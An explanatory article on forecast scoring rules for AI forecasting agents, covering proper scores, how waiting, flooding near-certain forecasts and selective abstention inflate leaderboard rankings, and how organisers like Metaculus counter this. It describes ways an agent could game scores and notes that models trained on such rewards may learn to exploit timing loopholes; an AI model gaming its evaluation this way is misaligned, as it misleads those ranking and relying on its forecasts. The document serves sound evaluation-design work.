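# Designing forecast scoring rules that AI forecasters cannot game through submission timing

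## Forecasting agents, questions and proper scoring rules

A forecast scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a number. The US Weather Bureau was testing one on its rain forecasts by 1950. Tournament organisers and AI developers now use the same kind of formula to rank, pay and train language models that forecast elections, company filings and geopolitical events. Under the rules in common use, a forecaster provably gets the best score on average by reporting the probability it actually believes. But many evaluations also let the forecaster choose when to answer, how often to revise and which questions to take on, and the proof does not cover those choices. An agent can use them to raise its score without forecasting any better. Designing a rule that prevents this is difficult because people usually want forecasts early, when there is the least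 evidence.

### What a forecasting agent does

A forecasting agent is a program built around a large language model that outputs a prediction that can be scored. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent starts with the question and the information available at the time. It takes an action, such as a web search, adds the result to its working state, and repeats until it outputs a probability. A model that answers directly from the prompt is the limiting case, with one pass and no searching.

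The agent in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can search a dated news archive, read full articles, and run code for base rates or simulations. It then reports a probability for each possible outcome. An optional notebook carries its current estimate and open questions to the next date on which it forecasts. Competition entries can be more elaborate. GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot tournament on Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts. According to its maker, it runs several news and web research services in parallel, combines the results of repeated model runs, and checks the forecast against the platform's rules before submitting it.

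According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), most agents accumulate search results in the model's context. The paper's system instead updates a probability and a summary of the evidence after every step, so it can submit a current forecast at any point.

### The life of a question

A typical question from the spring tournament was whether OpenAI would file its first papers for a stock-market listing before March 15, 2026. Metaculus attaches three dates to such a question. Forecasters can answer during the forecast window, which runs from the open date to the closing date. The resolution date is when the platform expects to know the outcome. The closing date must be at least an hour before the resolution date and can be much earlier.

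Resolution is the moment when the outcome is established and scoring becomes possible. On Metaculus, an administrator resolves a yes-or-no question as Yes or No. If the facts remain too unclear, the administrator resolves it as Ambiguous, and if events overturn an assumption behind the question, the administrator annuls it. Ambiguous and annulled questions are not scored. A question can also resolve early. For example, a filing by OpenAI in February would have settled the question at once.

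Within the window, a Metaculus forecast stays in force until its author replaces it. An agent that submits 30% on Monday and returns on Friday has a standing forecast of 30% until then. Other systems don't allow revisions. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a blockchain-based benchmark that takes one sealed set of forecasts from each agent in each round.

### Scores that reward honest reporting

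Concern about gaming dates back to the earliest scoring rules. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that verification schemes tempted weather forecasters into "playing the system". He observed that it was often easier to work out how each possible forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather.

His remedy was the squared gap between the probability and what happened. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the reported probability of Yes, and let x be 1 if the answer turns out to be Yes and 0 if it turns out to be No. The Brier score is then

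(p − x)²

and lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 1, and a report of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier himself added up the squared gaps for both rain and no rain, so his version ran from 0 to 2. Benchmarks whose questions have several possible answers still sum over the options, which is why some of the Brier scores that researchers publish look alarmingly high to anyone used to the binary form.

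The other standard choice is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, with a maximum of 0 and no minimum. The log score heavily penalizes false certainty. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

Both scores are strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's own probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. It credits the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

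Plausible rules can fail this test. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer, and a forecaster is asked whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster reports about 17% and expects a score of 0.72. A forecaster who reports 5% expects 0.80. Metaculus uses this example to show why this score rewards exaggeration.

The Brier score passes, and the proof is short. Let q be the probability that the forecaster actually holds. With probability q the answer is Yes and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it is No and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

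q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls p, which appears only in the first term, (p − q)². This term is zero when p equals q, the probability the forecaster believes, and any other report adds a positive penalty. The second term, q(1 − q), comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, and no choice of p can reduce it.

The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p < q and negative when p > q, so the honest report, p = q, again maximizes the expected score.

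Metaculus shows its users a friendlier version of the log score, called the Baseline score. On a yes-or-no question, it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns +100. In Metaculus's worked example, a forecaster believes that Yes has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% earns 68 points if the answer is Yes and loses 132 if it is No, so the expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about +28. Reporting 90% would earn 85 points or lose 232, which lowers the expected score to about +21. At 99%, a wrong answer loses 564 points and the expected score is −34. Excess caution also lowers the expected score, to +24 for a report of 70%.

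Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who reports 90% instead of 80% scores better if the event happens, but loses enough if it doesn't that exaggerating lowers their expected score. The exaggerated forecast will still usually beat the honest one on a single question, so a ranking needs many questions to reward honesty reliably. Honest reporting is guaranteed to maximize the expected score only if the forecaster values early and late scores equally. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that this guarantee fails for events with no fixed date if the forecaster discounts later payoffs.

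### What properness leaves open

The proof takes q as given and shows which number a forecaster should report on one question at one moment. It does not compare answering today with answering next week, making one submission with making twenty, or answering this question with answering an easier one. Each of those choices changes q, and with it the term q(1 − q), which the forecaster could not change by misreporting.

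*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket to 12 language models. Each model forecast the same event at several fixed dates, seeing only the news published by each date. With research tools, the average Brier score, summed over all options, fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without the tools it stayed flat, which suggests that the improvement came from the accumulating news. Because the experimenters set the dates, no model could improve its score by choosing when to forecast, as an agent that picks its own dates can.

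Foresight Arena shows how easy the gap is to overlook. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that proper scores, unlike trading profits, cannot be improved through timing. That claim holds only if an agent's information is fixed, but the reference agent they supply waits by default until the last ten minutes before the deadline to do its expensive research, so that it has the freshest information.

Agents can also time their forecasts badly without seeking an advantage. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 and let agents choose which of 330 questions to answer and when. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar, until the researchers added prompts urging them to update. Even then, Qwen3.6 Plus forecast on only 36.7% of the questions, while every other model forecast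 on all of them. The scoring rule was proper but did not prevent this behavior, which looks more like passivity than strategy.

Economists have treated the timing of reports as part of the contract with a forecaster. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) compares rewards that depend on when a report arrives with rewards for a single report at the end, and asks which gets the forecaster to do more research. The answer depends on whether encouraging effort when the forecaster holds one belief necessarily weakens it when they hold another. There is therefore no general reason to assume that a scoring rule should ignore when a report arrives.

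### Well-timed forecasts and the uses of a score

A forecast is well-timed if the forecaster submits it while the answer is still useful and revises it when the evidence changes. Even an excellent estimate may help no one if it arrives an hour before the announcement, and an early estimate becomes outdated if the forecaster never revisits it.

Forecast users have long asked for more than accuracy. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, aimed to improve the accuracy, precision and timeliness of forecasts through its *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* programme, and the programme's call for proposals also mentioned early warning. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three qualities of a forecast: how well it matches the forecaster's judgment, how well it matches the outcome, and how much it benefits people who make decisions with it. Properness gives forecasters an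 incentive to report their true judgment, and the score measures accuracy, but neither captures the benefit to decision makers, where most of the value of good timing lies.

How much timing should count depends on the score's purpose. If the aim is to compare skill, every agent should answer the same questions at the same moment with access to the same news, and there is no reason to reward speed. The main Metaculus bot tournaments come close to this by ranking bots on a spot peer score, which compares each bot with the other forecasters at one preset moment. Metaculus (2026) tells bot makers that these tournaments do not require bots to update their forecasts.

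Someone who pays for live forecasts, by contrast, wants an early forecast and prompt updates to it. A score taken at one moment would serve that buyer badly, because an agent would have no reason to revise its forecast after that moment. The same announcement points bot makers to the $7,500 Market Pulse tournament, where bots must keep their forecasts current for as long as a question is open.

During training, a developer can set the forecast dates so that the model practises on thin evidence as well as rich evidence. In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues trained a model on 1,028 resolved events at several dates each, 3,965 event-date pairs in all, with the negative Brier score as the main reward at every date. This did better than training on one date per event. GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt the same question several times and rewards each attempt relative to the group.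 Ye and colleagues found that subtracting the group's average reward leaves honest reporting optimal, but that also dividing by the spread of the rewards, as standard GRPO does, can shift the optimal forecast away from the true probability, even though the underlying score is proper.

### When the forecaster is software

The scores were developed for human forecasters, who each have limited time and a single reputation. Both limits are looser for software. In FutureSim, a full run of GPT 5.5 used 12.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 38,000 per question for three months of research and revision. Another update from a model still costs something, but far less than one from a human analyst. A rule that rewards frequent revision may therefore attract many revisions, whether or not they are useful.

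An operator can also run many copies of a bot at little expense. For the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots against one another, all running on the same prompt. An entrant could do the same and hope that one copy gets lucky, but Metaculus's tournament rules allow each user only one bot that can win prizes. A program can also time submissions without anyone staying awake or watching the clock. For example, the Foresight Arena agent's ten-minute wait is a configuration setting that its operator can apply to every round at any hour.

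Unlike a human forecaster, a model may have learned to forecast by being trained on the score itself. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward and tried different scores for missing forecasts. One scheme gave a missing forecast a Brier score of 1.0, the worst possible. Another gave it 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, so a model that could do no better than 50% lost nothing by not answering. Such choices can affect behaviour. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared training on the Brier score alone with a reward that added a bonus for correct answers. With the bonus, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples and made low-confidence guesses on hard questions instead. A person has to notice a loophole in a scoring rule before setting out to exploit it, but if a training reward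 lets a model choose when or how often to forecast, the model may learn to exploit that choice without anyone having looked for a loophole.

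## Why a later honest forecast scores better

An agent that can choose when to submit can exploit that choice most simply by waiting. If it waits for more evidence and then reports exactly what it believes, its expected score is at least as good as if it had answered at once. This is true of every proper scoring rule, so organisers cannot remove the advantage by switching from the Brier score to the log score.

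### Why waiting pays under every proper score

Write S(r, x) for the score of a report r when the outcome is x, with higher scores better. An agent whose belief is q expects

q S(r, 1) + (1 − q) S(r, 0).

For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in q. Because honesty is optimal under a proper rule, the honest agent's expected score, G(q), equals the value of the highest line at each q. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, so a straight line joining two points on the curve never passes below it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the intuition that better-informed experts should expect higher scores. For the Brier score, where lower is better, the curve is upside down. *U-Calibration* (2023) gives it as q(1 − q), the term the forecaster could not reduce in the earlier proof. It peaks at 0.25 for a belief of 50% and falls to zero for beliefs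 of 0% and 100%.

News can change a rational agent's belief, but the agent cannot expect that change to be upward or downward on average. If an agent at 50% expected next week's news to leave it at 60% on average, it would already have reason to say 60%. Its belief today, q, therefore equals the probability-weighted average of the beliefs q′ it might hold later.

Jensen's inequality joins the two facts. The average value of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so

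average of G(q′) ≥ G(average of q′) = G(q).

The left side is the score the agent expects if it waits, and the right side is the score it expects if it answers now. Under a strictly proper rule, waiting is strictly better whenever there is some chance that the news will change the agent's belief. For the Brier score, waiting lowers the expected score by exactly the variance of q′. An agent therefore gains the most from waiting on questions where news is likely to move its belief furthest.

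Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, prove a general version of this result. A forecast based on two pieces of information has an expected score at least as high as a forecast based on one of them, and the two scores are equal only if the extra piece never changes the prediction. The same advantage exists in decision-making. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem has a matching proper score, under which any piece of information is worth exactly as much as it is to the person making the decision. A proper score rewards that information regardless of when it arrived.

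### One question at three dates

Suppose an agent starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question. Halfway through the forecast window, the evidence will have moved it to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. On the last day, it will be at 99% or 1%. These beliefs are consistent. An agent at 90% halfway has about a 91% chance of ending at 99% and a 9% chance of ending at 1%, which averages to about 90%.

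| Time of forecast | Honest belief | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| Halfway | 90% or 10% | 0.09 | −0.325 |
| Last day | 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | −0.056 |

The agent forecasts honestly at every date, yet between the opening and the last day its expected Brier score improves about 25-fold and its expected log score moves about 12 times closer to zero.

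Waiting can still worsen the score on a single question. One time in ten, the halfway forecast favors the wrong outcome and scores 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 the agent would have received for forecasting at the opening. Over many questions, the gains from waiting outweigh these losses, as long as the agent updates soundly.

Language models do not always score better when they forecast later. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the forecasts of two trained agents as they gathered evidence. On 229 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, the agent trained with PPO improved its average Brier score from 0.200 to 0.160. The agent trained with GRPO became more confident, from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. Both agents improved on the two other question sets. More evidence therefore usually helped,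 but the theorem assumes that an agent gives new evidence its proper weight. A real agent may not, and so may score better by stopping early.

### When only the last forecast counts

Some evaluations score only the last forecast before resolution. Under such a rule, an early forecast that the agent later replaces has no effect on its score. If each forecast costs money to produce, the agent saves money by waiting until just before the cut-off.

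*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both this kind of rule and an alternative. In its benchmark, LiveMacroEval, agents estimate sixteen US economic indicators, such as inflation and payrolls, before the official release. The main score uses only each agent's last estimate before the release and measures how well it would have predicted the stock market's reaction. A second score places a simulated $1 bet every hour on the agent's current estimate, so its whole record counts. GPT-5's estimates of GDP growth for the March window led to 1,423 such bets. Zhao and colleagues ran every agent hourly, so none could skip the early hours. An agent that controlled its own schedule could have skipped every hour but the last without affecting its main score.

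### FutureSim: agents that choose when to answer

FutureSim, the replay of news from early 2026, gave agents that control. Goel and colleagues generated its 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles. All the questions opened on December 24, 2025, and resolved on 84 dates between January 1 and March 28. The environment has two actions, submitting a forecast and moving to the next day. Between these actions, an agent can search a news archive that stops at the simulated date and grows by about 244,000 articles over the run.

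The questions have no list of options. One asked who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. The agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability, and the total may fall short of 100%. Its score is the Brier skill score,

1 − Σ (p(o) − 1[o = y])²,

where y is the true answer, p(o) is the probability that the agent gave to answer o, and 1[o = y] is 1 for the true answer and 0 for any other. The sum covers every answer that the agent named, plus the true one if the agent missed it. Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, full confidence in a single wrong answer scores −1, and no forecast scores 0. In one forecast on the Nepal question, GPT 5.5 gave 34% to Balendra Shah, who did become prime minister, and 18%, 12%, 8% and 5% to four others. That forecast scores about 0.51.

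Goel and colleagues plot daily curves of the average skill score of the forecasts standing on each day, over all 330 questions, with unanswered questions counted as zero. A question's score stays fixed once it resolves, so the last point on each curve depends only on the final forecast for each question. An agent that answered each question the day before it resolved would finish with the same score as one that had held an equally good final forecast since December.

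GPT 5.5 was the only model to start with a positive skill score, and it improved throughout. By the end, its top answer was right on 24.8% of questions. Each model ran inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, prompts and memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved substantially in both a standard harness and one the researchers built for forecasting. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus improved only in the researchers' harness. In its standard harness, Qwen's skill score fell over the simulation as it grew overconfident in its existing forecasts.

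The models also varied in how often they revised. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its forecast on almost every question, which helped it recover from a weak start, while GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates. But revising was useful only when there was news. When the researchers stopped adding articles after the first day, GPT 5.5 finished with 17.9% of its top answers right. It still kept updating and grew more confident, and its skill score ended below zero.

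In a further experiment, months of standing forecasts gave GPT 5.5 no advantage in accuracy or skill score. When it answered each question separately, one day before the question resolved and with no earlier forecast to build on, it named the right answer 31.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% when it had followed the news day by day. The skill score was about the same both ways because the model spread its probabilities poorly over the possible answers.

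Forecasting early may even make an agent's later forecasts worse. Goel and colleagues started several models from Qwen's weak initial forecasts and let them revise. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, but all still scored below zero, the score for never forecasting. They stayed close to the initial forecasts, which an ideal agent would have discarded. Those forecasts were not their own, but an agent that commits early could plausibly stay too close to its own first forecast in the same way.

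### Does an agent that waits in FutureSim lose anything?

Under the published ranking, it does not. The agents' instructions, however, told them to maximise a different quantity, a time-weighted score, which the paper defines in an appendix as

100 × Σ over questions of (1/|T|) × Σ over days in T of the skill score on that day.

Here T is the set of days a question is open, and |T| is the number of those days. Each day before the agent's first forecast scores zero, so waiting lowers the agent's score only if the missed days would have earned more than zero.

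An honest agent with accurate beliefs would expect to score more by forecasting earlier. The proof that the skill score is proper also shows that an honest forecast's expected score is the sum of the squares of its probabilities, so it can't be negative. If GPT 5.5's Nepal probabilities were sound, its forecast had an expected score of about 0.17 a day. An agent that could have made that forecast at the start, but waited until halfway through the question's 72 days, would have given up an expected eight to nine points out of a possible 100.

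An overconfident agent has the opposite incentive. Every model except GPT 5.5 began with a negative average skill score, so it lost points on each early day that those forecasts stood. Such a model would have scored higher by submitting nothing until its forecasts earned positive scores on average.

In FutureSim, therefore, an agent that follows its instructions and knows its own accuracy has a reason to answer on the first day, but a developer who tunes an agent to climb the published ranking has no reason to make it answer that early.

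### Forecast error by days left

Measurements on real questions mostly agree with the theorem. The improvement that Forecast-Dojo found in models with research tools also appears on Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on live questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts at scheduled times on 1,367 events and gave every model the same news and market prices. Both the models and the market price generally had better Brier scores closer to resolution.

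The models and the market did not improve at the same rate as resolution approached. Several leading models beat the market far in advance, but the market incorporated breaking news faster and overtook them near resolution. Over the whole set, GPT-5 and the market nearly tied, at 0.184 and 0.187, although each led at different times. A comparison at a single lead time (the time left before resolution) could have favored either one, depending on the lead time chosen.

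Different lead times can also reverse the ranking of two agents when one is better throughout. In the worked question, suppose agent A always reports the probability that the evidence supports, while agent B is too cautious. B reports 70% halfway through, when the evidence supports 90%, and 80% on the last day, when the evidence supports 99%. B is equally cautious when the evidence points to No.

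| Expected Brier score | Halfway | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (accurate) | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Agent B (too cautious) | 0.13 | 0.046 |

A wins at both dates. But if A answers halfway and B answers on the last day, B scores 0.046 against A's 0.09 and ranks first. Adding more questions won't correct this, because the gap comes from the schedule, not luck.

### Grouping forecasts by lead time

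The obvious fix is to compare only forecasts made equally far ahead. An organiser can sort forecasts into groups, such as one to two days or one to four weeks before resolution, and rank the agents within each group. To produce a single ranking, the organiser must require every agent to answer in every group and give each group a fixed weight. Otherwise an agent can answer only in the groups closest to resolution, where scores are better.

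*Hindcast* (2026) takes the simplest version of this approach, replaying resolved prediction markets and having every model answer each question as of the same date, normally the day before the market closed. No model can gain by waiting, but the benchmark doesn't measure which model would have been best a month earlier. Yang and colleagues use several dates and drop forecasts from the last three hours because those mostly reflect access to live information. They also warn against comparing raw Brier scores across lead times, since the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled on the day.

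Forecasts made with the same time remaining can still draw on different information. In LiveMacroEval, GPT-5's estimates of US inflation for March 2026 stayed around 2.7% through early April, then jumped to around 3% on April 8, two days before the official release. A petroleum report came out that morning, and the Federal Reserve published its minutes that afternoon. An agent that answered at breakfast and one that answered in the evening would both belong in a two-day group, but only the second could have read either document. By contrast, *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, a student project, found that forecasts of film awards had already made their gains in accuracy by a week before the ceremony, probably because earlier awards had made the result predictable, so an agent would have gained little by waiting through the last week.

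The subject of the questions matters as well. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) grouped trades on Kalshi and Polymarket by the time left before the contract closed. For each group, Le estimated a slope that equals 1 when prices match how often events happen, apart from any general tilt towards Yes or No. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. On Kalshi, the slope was 1.83 for political prices between two days and a month ahead, and 0.69 for weather prices in the final hour. For sports prices, it was close to 1 over the last two days but reached 1.74 more than a month out. An agent that copied the market would therefore look underconfident on politics and overconfident on the next day's weather. Agents in the same lead-time group also need to answer the same questions, or the mix of subjects will influence the ranking.

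A comparison of whole platforms shows how much that mix can matter. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, a report published by Hypermind, itself a play-money market, Servan-Schreiber (2026) took Brier scores at the midpoint of each market's life to make platforms with very different timelines more comparable. Polymarket scored 0.165 and Kalshi 0.199. After he reweighted both to match the subjects on Hypermind, they scored 0.155 and 0.151, which put Kalshi ahead. The midpoint is only a rough match in time, since it falls six months before the end of a year-long market and a few days before the end of a weekly one. Servan-Schreiber calls the comparison suggestive and says a conclusive one would need forecasts on identically worded questions at the same moments.

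Narrower lead-time groups solve some of these problems but leave fewer forecasts in each, so luck affects the scores more. Wide groups bring back the incentive to wait, because an agent can answer near the end of each one. Organisers also have to decide which date to measure lead time from. If an election result is clear on Tuesday but the platform resolves the question on Thursday, an agent that answers one day before resolution can already know the result. If an event can settle a question early, nobody knows the lead time when the forecast is made.

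### When waiting does no harm

Waiting seems harmless if only the final forecast's accuracy matters. For example, a trader preparing for an inflation release at a known hour wants the best possible estimate shortly before it, and has no use for one from three weeks earlier. A rule that scores the last forecast suits this trader well. An agent that waits then serves the trader, as long as every agent faces the same cut-off and it leaves the trader time to act.

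The objection fails for other purposes, such as comparing forecasting skill. When agents choose when to submit, a worse forecaster can outscore a better one, as agent B did. Even a shared cut-off can mislead if it comes too late, because the agent with the fastest news feed may win however well or badly it reasons.

In the worked question, the expected Brier score of an honest forecast falls by 0.24 between the opening and the last day, and 0.16 of that fall has happened by halfway. Anyone who can see an honest forecast at that point gets two-thirds of the improvement. Under a rule that counts only the last forecast, the agent's score is no worse if it withholds its forecast until the end of the window, even though people who have to act sooner go without it.

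## Flooding, abstention and the choice of questions

A leaderboard has to combine an agent's scores on many forecasts into one number, usually their average or sum. Under either method, an agent can game the leaderboard by waiting to forecast a question until the answer is almost clear, or by filling its record with questions that are already nearly settled and skipping the difficult ones.

### Averages and totals

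Take an agent that has made 20 serious forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.20. It then adds 180 forecasts of 99% in cases where 99% is the right probability. Each of these has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, so the new average is about

(20 × 0.20 + 180 × 0.0099) / 200 ≈ 0.029.

The average has improved almost sevenfold, although the 20 serious forecasts are no better than before. A rival that answered only those 20 questions and scored 0.10 now ranks far behind. Submitting many near-certain forecasts to improve an average or a total is called flooding. A proper score does not prevent it, because every forecast in the example is honest.

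Adding up scores rewards volume more directly, if the scores are usually positive. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, an honest forecast of 99% has an expected score of about +92, compared with +28 for one of 80%. The 180 easy forecasts would add around 16,500 points, more than 500 honest forecasts at 80% would add. Metaculus accepts some of this on purpose, because it wanted one score that users could reliably raise with time and effort as well as skill. It aims its Baseline ranking at people who like to forecast every question on the site.

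Summing the penalties has the opposite effect. The Brier scores of the 20 serious forecasts sum to 4, and those of all 200 forecasts sum to about 5.8. An agent that never answers gets a total of 0, which is the best possible score.

Some totals even reward forecasters who know nothing about the question. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved this for a total of relative Brier scores. A relative Brier score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the average Brier score of the others. Squared error is convex, so the average of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts score on average. Anyone who submits the average forecast therefore scores at least as well as they would by leaving the question blank, and better whenever the others disagree. Metaculus's points system at the time had a similar weakness. One of the two, a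 top-50 forecaster there, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median. They also found at least one forecaster in the top ten who had done worse than the community forecast on the same questions, and who probably ranked that high by answering a large number of them.

### Two kinds of flooding

The 180 easy forecasts could all be on one question. An agent might wait until the last day and then submit 99% every few minutes, and a leaderboard that averages over submissions would count each one. Allowing only one score per question per time slot prevents this. If the slot is a day, the 180 submissions count as one, and the agent's average is (20 × 0.20 + 0.0099) / 21, or about 0.19.

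If the 180 forecasts are on 180 different questions, the same rule leaves the average at 0.029. Questions with near-certain answers are easy to find. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and found that half of those market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If a price of 95% is right, an agent that copies it has an expected Brier score of 0.0475. The agent can see the price before deciding whether to answer.

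Excluding questions with extreme probabilities would stop the flooding, but organisers would also lose useful forecasts. Metaculus says that consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90% are among the things it most wants to forecast, and gives this as a reason for preferring the log score.

### How selective an agent should be

An agent that wants a low average Brier score should answer a question only if it expects to beat its existing average. Sempere and Lawsen calculated that an agent that knows every probability exactly and has an average of p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p. With an average of 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9, the agent should skip anything between 10% and 90%. A forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen its average whatever happened, because even the better of its two possible scores is above 0.3², or 0.09. A better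 agent, with an average of 0.0475, should skip anything between 5% and 95%.

Averaging the difference between the agent's score and the crowd's shifts the incentive to abstain to questions where the crowd is already nearly right. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5%, and an agent knows for certain that it won't happen. Reporting 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025, or 0.005 on the scale that sums over both outcomes. In Sempere and Lawsen's experience, good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average. An agent with that record would lower its average by answering, even though it knows the outcome.

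The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores on its main set to the question and 0.5% to the model. The paper warns that seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, and it does not extend the result to leaderboards in general. But even a much smaller imbalance would let an agent climb a leaderboard further by changing its questions than by improving its forecasts.

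It is less certain how well an agent could choose which questions to skip. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gave 287 questions to agents built on eight frontier models. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Skipping those questions would have improved every agent's average score, but the researchers could identify them only after the outcomes were known, whereas an agent would need to recognise them beforehand.

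Language models, or the software around them, can do this to some extent in other tasks. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) used the probabilities from a second model to judge how reliable an agent's outputs were, and kept only the half with the highest confidence. Accuracy rose on all five sets of results, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. On 149 complete task runs, it rose from 77.2% to 86.7%. *I-CALM* (2026) uses only the prompt, without retraining, to change when a model answers and when it says "I don't know". Neither paper tested forecasts, and a model may find it easier to recognize that it has made a mistake in calling a software tool than that its election forecast is likely to be wrong.

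A model is often right to decline to answer. *I-CALM* argues that a lower answer rate is not a loss in itself if the model withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, and someone acting on a forecast may well prefer none to a bad one. But agents that decline different shares of the questions are hard to compare. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that accuracy over answered questions leaves out the value lost by declining. It instead adjusts one method's confidence threshold until both methods answer the same share of the questions, then compares them. A forecasting leaderboard could do the same, but two agents with the same answer rate may still answer different questions.

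### Metaculus's search for a minimum

Metaculus ran into this problem when it designed a ranking for people who prefer to forecast a few questions well. It used the peer score, which is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the others on the same question. The first version ranked users by their average peer score, with no minimum number of questions. The winners had each forecast fewer than five questions and had been extremely lucky.

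The second version required forecasts on at least 30 questions, and nearly all the winners now had forecast on between 30 and 40. When Metaculus raised or lowered the minimum, the top ranks still went to people who had answered between one and 20 questions more than the minimum.

Luck alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a forecaster's peer scores typically vary by 40 points from one question to the next. Luck then shifts an average over four questions by about 20 points, an average over 30 by about 7, and an average over 100 by about 4. In a large field, the highest averages therefore tend to belong to forecasters who answered only the minimum number of questions. Raising the minimum reduces the effect of luck on the top averages, but forecasters who answer only the minimum are still the most likely to have a high average by luck.

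For users who have forecast fewer than 40 questions, Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a peer score of 0 until there are 40. Users who are one question short therefore stay on the list, but a newcomer with four questions averaging +50 gets 200/40, or +5, and ranks below someone with 40 questions averaging +10.

The incentives now change at the fortieth question. Until then, the system divides every total by 40, so forecasters benefit from answering any question with a positive expected peer score. After that, the ranking is a plain average, so a forecaster averaging +20 gains only from questions on which they expect to score above +20. Metaculus acknowledges that the ranking may discourage strategic users from answering some questions. It raised the idea of letting forecasters declare irrevocably, before their first forecast on a question, whether it will count. That would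 keep them contributing to the crowd forecast, but it would also let them openly choose which questions are scored.

Zero-filling does not completely remove the advantage of a short record. With the same 40-point variation, luck moves the final score by about 2 points for a forecaster with four questions, 6 for one with 40 and 4 for one with 100. Luck still matters most at exactly 40 questions, but there is no longer an abrupt drop on one side of that number.

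Contests for AI agents also use minimums. CrunchDAO's *Numinous*, which began a round of weekly prize payments in May 2026, ranks agents by Brier score once they have at least 200 events and counts only the last 600. A strictly proper score cannot guarantee that agents won't game the contest, though CrunchDAO states in the rules that "no gaming is possible" because the Brier score is strictly proper. Two other rules make gaming harder. The contest sends each active event to every registered agent, so an agent cannot seek out easy ones, and it scores a missing forecast at 0.25. The threshold is still a weakness because an agent with 200 results competes against agents with 600, so luck can affect its score more and its events are partly different.

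### What to do with an unanswered question

After fixing the list of questions, an organiser must still decide how to score the ones a forecaster skips. Each option makes skipping attractive in different circumstances.

| An unanswered question counts as | An agent gains by skipping when it expects |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the average covers answered questions only | to do worse than its own average |
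| A forecast of 50% (Brier score 0.25) | a Brier score above 0.25 |
| The crowd's score, or zero on a relative scale | to do worse than the crowd |
| The worst possible score | never |
| Nothing, but rivals face the same questions in pairwise comparison | to do worse against those rivals than it usually does |
| Nothing, but the score allows for difficulty | to do worse than its own adjusted average |

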